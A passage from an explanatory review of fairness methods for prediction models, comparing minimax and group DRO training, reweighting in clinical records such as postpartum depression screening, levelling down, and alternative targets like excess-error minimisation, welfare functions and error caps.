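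The effects may be larger or smaller in clinical practice than in the simulation. The models in the simulation had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.96, far higher than most clinical models. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.) With a weaker model, more people may lie near the threshold, where a small shift changes the decision. A clinic that found it unacceptable to miss a third of its ill patients would also probably choose a threshold below 50%. In the simulation, only the group label revealed a person's group, but in real records other inputs often reveal it even after developers remove race.

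### Worst-group training on hospital records

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested minimax training on real patients' records. They used the records of 212,140 Stanford hospital patients to predict death in hospital, stays of a week or more, and readmission within 30 days. They also predicted deaths among 21,139 and 30,680 intensive care patients from two other databases. They grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity.

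When predicting deaths at Stanford, the average-risk model had an AUC of 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men. By age, the AUC ranged from 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 45 down to 0.73 for both the youngest and the oldest. Pfohl and colleagues tried to improve on this model by training a separate model for each group, balancing the sampling, choosing settings by worst-group performance, and using five versions of group DRO.

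These methods rarely did better than average-risk training, either for the worst group or for any other. In one exception, balanced sampling roughly halved the calibration error (the average gap between predicted risks and actual frequencies) for Black patients. Choosing settings by worst-group AUC raised the overall AUC by 0.007 but didn't improve the worst group's. Martinez and colleagues found a large gain in intensive care with groups defined partly by survival, but no such gain appeared here with demographic groups.

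Group DRO sometimes did harm when the groups were age bands, especially to younger patients. This is partly because log-loss depends on how common the outcome is. At Stanford, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. A model that gave every patient the average death rate for their age band would have a log-loss of 0.17 for the older band and 0.04 for the younger one. Minimax training on log-loss would therefore focus on the older patients however well the model ranked them. Pfohl and colleagues subtracted this baseline from each group's loss. That version did the least damage in the age experiments but didn't beat average-risk training.

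These results fit the theory that average-risk training is already nearly optimal for every group when group membership can be recovered from the inputs and the model has high capacity. The inputs at Stanford included age, sex and race, and most of the models were neural networks. Pfohl and colleagues caution that worst-group training might help more with simpler models, smaller cohorts or more extreme imbalance, and their estimates for small groups were imprecise. To improve a group's predictions beyond what average-risk training achieves, they recommend collecting more data on its members or measuring something that makes their outcomes easier to predict.

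### Medical images

Medical images give the model less direct information about the patient's group, although networks may still infer it. In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) compared eleven training methods on ten sets of images, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. They trained more than 7,000 networks to make yes-or-no diagnoses, with groups defined by age, sex, race or skin type. The table averages their results over 18 combinations of dataset and grouping. A method would rank 1 only if it had the best worst-group AUC in every combination.

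| Training | Overall AUC | Worst-group AUC | Average rank, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-risk | 82.7% | 78.8% | 5.1 |
| Balancing by sampling rates | 83.1% | 76.7% | 6.1 |
| Group DRO | 82.5% | 78.2% | 5.7 |
| SWAD | 85.1% | 80.7% | 2.8 |

Neither balancing nor group DRO helped the worst group on average. The averages include some very small datasets, where results vary widely, but group DRO did no better on the two large chest X-ray datasets (222,793 and 370,955 images). Its overall AUC was 0.6 to 3.2 points lower than that of average-risk training in all six comparisons, and its worst-group AUC was higher in only one. When Zong and colleagues trained networks on one hospital's images and tested them on another's, again no method was significantly better than average-risk training.

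SWAD, the highest-ranked method, averages a network's parameters over many training steps and doesn't use group labels. Zong and colleagues report that even SWAD wasn't significantly better than average-risk training. But their test is demanding, because with eleven methods and 18 comparisons a difference must be about 3.6 ranks to be significant, and SWAD was ahead by 2.3. The result is therefore weak evidence against SWAD, though the averages give little reason to prefer group DRO.

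Choosing among average-risk models by their worst-group AUC on validation data, instead of their overall AUC, did help. On average, it raised the worst group's AUC on test images by about 1 point and lowered the overall AUC by about half a point. As with the misleading cues in Waterbirds and CelebA, group labels were useful for choosing a model even when they helped little in training.

Zong and colleagues used small networks, partly because some of the datasets had only a few hundred scans. *FairMedFM* (2024) provides a similar benchmark for 20 foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data. It describes research on the fairness of these models in medical imaging as still at an early stage.

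### When records miss illness in one group

All of these comparisons count a prediction as wrong when it disagrees with the recorded outcome. For some illnesses, the records are less complete for one group than for another. Postpartum depression is an example, because women from racial and ethnic minorities in the United States are less likely than white women to be screened and treated for it.

Two studies that measured postpartum depression differently found opposite racial patterns. *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models* (2021) used insurance records of 573,634 women on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. After adjustment for other risks, white women had about twice the odds of recognised postpartum depression that Black women had. Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood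 and Anxiety Disorders*, used depression questionnaires that a Los Angeles hospital gives to all patients after a live birth. Among 19,430 patients, minority patients had about 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of screening positive that non-Hispanic white patients had. The populations differ, so the contrast doesn't measure how much illness the insurance records miss, but unequal diagnosis probably explains much of the contrast.

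Independence weights therefore pushed the predictions in opposite directions. In the Medicaid data, a logistic regression flagged Black women 0.31 times as often as white women, and weighting raised the ratio to 0.79. Weighting also closed a 19-point gap in the share of recorded cases the model found. Removing race from the inputs raised the ratio only to 0.61.

In the Los Angeles data, the unweighted models missed a smaller share of cases among minority patients than among white patients, by an average of 18.4 points. With weighting, they missed a larger share among minority patients, by 1.8 points. Weighting also lowered the AUC in all six comparisons, by 0.004 to 0.026. The unweighted AUCs were already modest, between 0.61 and 0.635. Wong and colleagues warn that the weights may bring back a bias against minority patients. Several of these researchers later worked on the simulation, which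 reproduces this pattern with labels known to be accurate.

The weights can't be relied on to correct incomplete records, as an invented example shows. Group B makes up 80% of the population, has an illness rate of 10% and has complete records. Group A makes up the other 20%.

| True rate in group A | Share of A's cases recorded | Recorded rate in A | Rate in A after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
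| 14% | all | 14% | 10.8% |
| 14% | half | 7% | 9.4% |
| 7% | all | 7% | 9.4% |

In the second row, weighting closes only about a third of the gap between the apparent rate and the true one. In the third, the same weights make the model overestimate illness in group A. The recorded rates are identical in these two cases, so a developer needs outside evidence, such as a screening survey, to know whether the weights are correcting an error or adding one.

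Minimax training can go wrong in a different way, because it relies on recorded errors, which can differ from the true ones. In the second row, a model that never flagged anyone would have a recorded error of 7% in group A and 10% in group B. Minimax training would therefore give more weight to group B, even though the model's true error in group A would be 14%. Testing wouldn't reveal the mistake if the test records had the same gaps.

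### Models intended for use

Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, describe how an urban academic medical centre decided whether to use weights in a logistic regression that would alert clinicians to patients at risk of postpartum depression. The outcome came from diagnosis codes and clinicians' notes, and in 2019 the recorded rate among non-white patients was less than half the rate among white patients. The table gives results for 8,007 deliveries that year, with an alert for any predicted risk above 30%.

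| Version of the model | Recorded cases found | Alerts that were correct | Alert rate, non-white relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, including race | 95% | 48% | 0.40 |
| Retrained without race | 94% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Weights based on recorded rates | 66% | 75% | 0.49 |
| Weights based on a published rate, without race | 72% | 70% | 0.47 |

The published rate, 1 in 7, was meant to allow for undiagnosed cases. Neither set of weights brought the alert rates closer together than removing race did, and both reweighted models found far fewer cases. Compared with the model retrained without race, the version in the third row would have missed about 220 more of the 788 recorded cases while avoiding about 140 false alarms. Liu and colleagues chose the model without race. They considered a missed case worse than a false alarm because an alert would lead to patient education, a social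 work referral or lifestyle counselling. Reviewers from the health system had also doubted that clinicians would know what to do when an alert gave race as a reason.

The drop in detected cases is surprisingly large. Independence weights leave the total weight of ill and healthy patients unchanged, so on their own they shouldn't make a model predict illness much less often. Some other difference in how the versions were trained may have lowered the predicted risks. If so, a lower alert threshold could have caught many of the missed cases. The hospital's choice is therefore better evidence of what matters to a health system than of how well the weights can work.

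In a better-known case, Obermeyer and colleagues studied commercial algorithms that recommended patients for preventive care. As *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health* recounts, the algorithms predicted health care costs and gave white patients higher risk scores than African American patients. Changing the label from costs to the number of active chronic conditions reduced the bias. Weighting the cost records by group error would have improved cost predictions for the worst-served group, but those patients did not need better cost predictions.

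All the clinical comparisons of weighting described here use simulated people or past records, and none covers lending or hiring. They measure which patients a model would have flagged, but not what happened to anyone after an organisation began using a reweighted model. At the hospital that Liu and colleagues describe, finding more cases in one group would help only if clinicians acted on the alerts, patients accepted the support, and the support worked as well for that group as for others.

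## Arguments over whether the highest error is the right target

Even with accurate records and a working solver, developers have to decide whether the highest group error is the right thing to minimise. Supporters of minimax training argue that it harms one group only when this helps another that is worse off, and that no group has a higher error than it would under a model with equal errors across groups. Both arguments hold only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

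### Minimax compared with equal errors

Martinez and colleagues call the first property "no unnecessary harm", and they ensure it by considering only models on the Pareto front. Without that restriction, minimax training can raise one group's error without lowering another's. If group B's error can't go below 20%, a model with 20% error on group B has the lowest possible maximum error whether its error on group A is 5% or 15%.

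With three groups, restricting the choice to the front isn't quite enough. Suppose one model on the front has group errors of 20%, 15% and 5%, another has 20%, 10% and 9%, and no model has a lower maximum. Choosing the first model over the second harms the middle group to help the group that was already best off. Lexicographic minimax rules this out by minimising the highest error, then the second highest among the models that tie, and so on. But estimated errors almost never tie exactly, so it changes little unless the developer treats nearly equal errors as ties. Like ordinary minimax, it also puts the smallest gain for the worst group ahead of any loss to the others.

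The comparison with equal errors relies on the fact that a model with the same error on every group can't have a lower error than the lowest worst-group error any model can achieve. Martinez and colleagues also show that if a model on the Pareto front has equal group errors, it is a minimax model, so equalizing errors conflicts with minimizing the highest error only when no such model exists.

The argument holds only if both models come from the same class and use the same information. In the noise-free two-slope example, a model with a separate slope for each group has zero error in both, so it is an equal-error model that beats the best single slope for everyone. The minimax solution must also be exact, which it often isn't for classifiers, and the guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to new data.

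Both models must also be judged by the same measure of error. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) points out that minimax fairness counts only low accuracy or high log-loss as harm, although a low rate of detection or selection can also harm a group. A model with the lowest maximum error rate may therefore miss more of one group's cancers than a model that equalises detection rates.

Minimising the gap between groups is yet another aim. Three groups might have errors of 10%, 20% and 30% under one model and 14%, 15% and 31% under another. The second model has a smaller gap, even though its lowest and highest errors are both higher. It can still be on the Pareto front, because it has a lower error for the middle group.

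### Levelling down

Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better off worse off without helping anyone else. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to levelling down in prediction models, using the example of an imagined lung cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Developers can flag more Black patients, accepting some false alarms, until further gains would reduce accuracy too much. If a gap remains, they can close it only by missing more cancers in white patients, which helps no Black patient.

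Standard fairness methods tend to close a gap partly by lowering the higher group's rate. Changing the decision on a borderline case reduces accuracy only slightly, so a method that maximises accuracy subject to equality changes borderline cases in both groups, raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran a reweighting method from an IBM toolkit on the German Credit data. They acknowledge that such results don't show whether the men's loss was necessary for the women's gain. In a further test on the Adult data, they raised the share of women predicted to have high incomes to the men's level without changing the men's share. This typically reduces overall accuracy more than moving both groups' shares toward each other.

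Fairness methods can make neural networks less accurate for every group. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow and colleagues compared seven kinds of fairness method with ordinary training on CelebA. Every existing method lowered accuracy for the worse-served sex, averaged over 13 labels. The networks had almost no training error, so constraints on the training data had almost nothing to correct. The methods could still narrow the gap between the sexes on new images by making the networks less accurate overall.

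Gap measures can also worsen when a model improves. When Zietlow and colleagues added synthetic images to 10,000 real ones, overall accuracy rose from 89.4% to 89.6% and worst-group accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in detection rates grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points. They recommend judging models by the worst group's error instead, at least where the harm to people comes from errors.

Levelling down also happens in deployed systems. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers advertisements for opportunities such as jobs. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved results on the settlement's measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the advertisements. The settlement did not prohibit meeting its targets this way.

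Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, note that G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin defend equality as the best account of justice even when it requires levelling down. Cohen and Temkin are describing justice before any compromise with other values, so one can hold that a levelled-down screening system is more just in one respect and still refuse to use it.

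Hertweck and colleagues give a more practical reason to care about gaps: they can be signs of structural injustice. In one of their examples, all the students deserve a B, but a teacher gives every student from one group a C. In another, two lists of six wages have the same lowest wage, but on one list the three lowest wages all go to the marginalised group. A rule based only on the worst-off person's wage ranks the lists equally. Rawls himself gave fair equality of opportunity priority over helping the worst off. A developer following Rawls would therefore first reject models that show such injustice, a step that minimax training omits, and only then maximise the position of the worst off.

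These are good reasons to measure gaps and investigate their causes, but they don't justify making a working cancer detector worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow that levelling down can be a useful tactic, as when a county in Oregon suspended all marriage licences to press for same-sex marriage. They also accept it when groups compete for something scarce, because removing one group's unfair advantage then frees places for another. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a compromise for other cases, which is to seek equality without letting any group fall below its own baseline.

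### What equality costs

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, proves a limit on how cheaply any decision rule can bring two groups' errors together. Let group b have share p of the population and a lowest possible error m above zero, and let ε be everyone else's error divided by group b's. The average error is then at least

- εm, if ε is at most 1
- (1 − p)εm, if ε is above 1.

Suppose group b is 10% of people and its error can't go below 20%, while everyone else's can be as low as 2%. The lowest possible average error is 3.8%. If the errors must be equal (ε = 1), the average is at least 20%.

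The trade-off between fairness and cost that Than describes applies to equalizing error across groups, not to minimizing the highest group error (minimax). The theorem defines groups by their inputs and allows every possible rule, so one rule can reach 20% error for group b and 2% for everyone else. That rule has both the lowest average error and the lowest maximum error.

Than's second theorem concerns tasks where a perfect rule exists but the learner has limited data. For every learning method, the expected ratio ε is at least 1/4 on some of these tasks, when the ratio's denominator is kept from falling below a set minimum. This bound doesn't support Than's conclusion that limited data make unequal errors unavoidable, because equal errors have a ratio of 1, which the bound allows. A third result is that a model class can cause unequal errors if it can't represent an accurate rule for some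 group, which agrees with the earlier proofs on limited capacity.

### When the worst group is also the noisiest

Minimax training has its own problem when one group's outcomes are harder to predict. In the two-slope example, noise in group B's outcomes moves the minimax slope towards zero, which is the best slope for group B. The table compares the slope that minimises the highest error with the slope that minimises the highest excess error.

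| Noise variance in B | Minimax slope | Errors, A / B | Slope for excess error | Errors, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5625 / 0.5625 | 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 / 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 / 2.25 |

With a noise variance of 2, moving the slope from 0.5 to 0 lowers group B's error by 0.25 and raises group A's by 0.75. Group A has nine times as many people, so the change adds 27 times as much total error as it removes. The excess-error target keeps the slope at 0.5 in both cases because the noise cancels out of the comparison.

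Agarwal and Zhang proposed minimizing the highest excess error in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022). They construct a case with two models and two groups in which the model that minimizes the highest error has a highest excess error of 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the other model. They also note that neither target is always preferable, since each can give the better model for a particular group.

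Defenders of minimax can reply that a wrong prediction does the same harm whether or not it was avoidable. At a slope of 0.5, group B's error is still nine times group A's. Noise also depends on what the developer chose to measure. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention pulse oximeters that overestimated blood oxygen in minority patients and delayed their treatment for COVID-19. If a model relies on such a device, part of its error counts as unavoidable, so minimising excess error would give those patients no extra weight for that part. Minimax would give them more weight, but if the model is already as accurate as the faulty readings allow, only a better device can reduce their error.

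### The case for average accuracy

A utilitarian would choose the model that causes the least total harm. If every error does equal harm, that is the model with the lowest average error. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, suggests that this choice may also be fair, because it counts everyone's losses equally. On CelebA, group DRO added several errors on other faces for each one it prevented on blond men. A utilitarian would accept that trade only if the errors it prevented were several times as harmful as those it added.

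Utilitarians can still favour reweighting when some errors do more harm than others, but they would set fixed weights based on that harm. Minimax reweighting instead keeps raising the worst group's weight until the highest group error stops falling, however much this worsens results for everyone else.

Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. Rigobon says the answer depends on how averse they are to risk. Someone who cared only about their expected loss would choose the lowest average error, and only someone extremely averse to risk would insist on the lowest maximum error.

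It is also unclear whether to prioritise the worst-off group or the worst-off person. Group minimax averages the errors within each group, so a person the model serves badly gets no priority if their group does well overall. Rigobon thinks a rule for individuals is closer to Rawls's thought experiment, while Hertweck and colleagues point out that Rawls illustrated his principle with the average prospects of social classes. Minimising the highest individual loss can make the whole model depend on one outlier. In Rigobon's experiments, more complex models sometimes lowered both the average and the highest individual loss, so a better model can make the ethical choice less pressing.

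### Allowing for what each group can achieve

Let m_k be the lowest error any model in the class could reach on group k. The excess-error target is to minimise

max_k (e_k(h) − m_k).

Another possible target is the largest gap between a group's error and m_k, the lowest error achievable on group k. Minimizing this gap protects each group from avoidable error, but the developer has to estimate m_k, usually by training a separate model for each group, and the estimate is unreliable for a small group. If the model can fit the training data perfectly, every m_k is zero on that data and the target is the same as ordinary minimax. The developer then needs held-out data to estimate how m_k differs between groups.

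Han and colleagues object that excess error treats a unit of error as equally important in every group. They instead compare groups by the share of the possible improvement they receive. If b_k is group k's error under a simple baseline, such as predicting the overall mean, the aim is to maximise

min_k (b_k − e_k(h)) / (b_k − m_k).

In one of their examples, a model predicts income from age in North Dakota, where the possible improvement was about ten times as large for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the highest excess error gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and white workers −74%, so white workers did worse than under the baseline. Maximising the lowest relative improvement gave both groups 57%. Han and colleagues show that this second method matches a classical solution to bargaining problems. The method guarantees that no group does worse than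 under the baseline, and changing the units of one group's loss doesn't affect the result.

But the figures imply that equalizing the groups' percentages of possible improvement raised non-white workers' error by nearly twice as much as it lowered white workers'. That is fairer only if those percentages matter more than the errors themselves.

A group with almost nothing to gain can also limit how much the other groups improve. In the two-slope example, with a baseline of predicting zero, group B cannot improve, so the formula divides by zero. If group B's best slope were 0.1 instead of 0, the formula would give a slope of 0.18. This would keep group B's excess error below 0.01 but leave group A's error at 0.67. Minimising the highest excess error would give a slope of 0.55 and an excess error of about 0.20 for both groups.

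### Targets between the average and the maximum

Instead of a single worst group, developers can protect the worst few. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, mix the average error with the average over the worst-served share α of the population. If p_k is group k's share, the second part is

the lowest value, over all η, of η + (1/α) Σ_k p_k max(0, e_k(h) − η).

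With ten equal groups and α at 30%, this target is the mean of the three highest errors. Suppose those are 30%, 28% and 26%, and a new model makes all three 29%. The maximum falls by a point but the mean rises by a point, so the new model scores worse on this target. The target depends less on one small group's noisy error estimate than the maximum does. However, it can improve even when the worst group's error rises, if the errors of the next-worst groups fall enough, and the choice of α is hard to justify.

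Another of their targets gives some weight to equality without rewarding levelling down:

average error + κ Σ_k p_k max(0, e_k(h) − average error), with κ between 0 and 1.

For two equal groups with errors of 10% and 30%, the value at κ = 1 is 25%. Raising the first group's error to 30% closes the gap but increases the value to 30%. But the target still counts unavoidable noise as inequality and doesn't cap any one group's error.

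Welfare functions move smoothly from the average to the maximum. Rigobon uses

(1/λ) ln Σ_k p_k exp(λ e_k(h)),

though his version for groups replaces p_k with equal shares. As λ approaches zero, the formula above approaches the average error, while his group version approaches balancing. Large values approach the maximum in both. Among the four invented models from the first section, a λ of 5 selects the average-risk model, 10 selects the balanced one and 50 selects the minimax one.

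The function gives every group some weight, and gives more to groups with higher errors. If one group's error is 10 points above another's, each of its examples gets 2.7 times the weight at λ = 10 and 148 times at λ = 50. A noisy group can therefore still dominate training. λ is also hard to interpret because its effect depends on the units of the loss.

In *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, Cousins (2021) uses standard axioms about welfare to derive a family of measures of total harm that includes the average and the maximum. The axioms narrow the choice of measure, but someone still has to decide how much priority to give the worst off. Cousins also shows that, for measures between the average and the maximum, minimising harm from errors generally isn't equivalent to maximising welfare from correct answers.

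Capping every group's error, as the relaxed version of MinimaxFair does, makes the ethical choice more explicit. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a similar rule for other harms, such as a minimum detection rate for every group. A cap limits each group's error to an agreed level, but it gives no further priority to groups already below that level. It may also be impossible to meet if a group's outcomes are too noisy.

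The table applies these targets to the two-slope example with a noise variance of 2 in group B. It omits relative improvement because that target is undefined in this example.

| Target | Slope | Error, A | Error, B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.90 | 0.01 | 2.81 | 0.29 |
| Cap of 2.5 on each group | 0.71 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 0.33 |
| Welfare function, λ = 1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 2.28 | 0.42 |
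| Highest excess error | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.45 |
| Average over the worst-served 20% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.45 |
| Highest error, ordinary or lexicographic | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.10 |

The cap of 2.5 achieves 38% of the possible reduction in group B's error, with only 5% of the increase in average error that minimax causes. These percentages depend on the cap chosen, and no cap below 2 can be met. Developers therefore need to know the lowest error each group could reach before anyone can sensibly set a cap.
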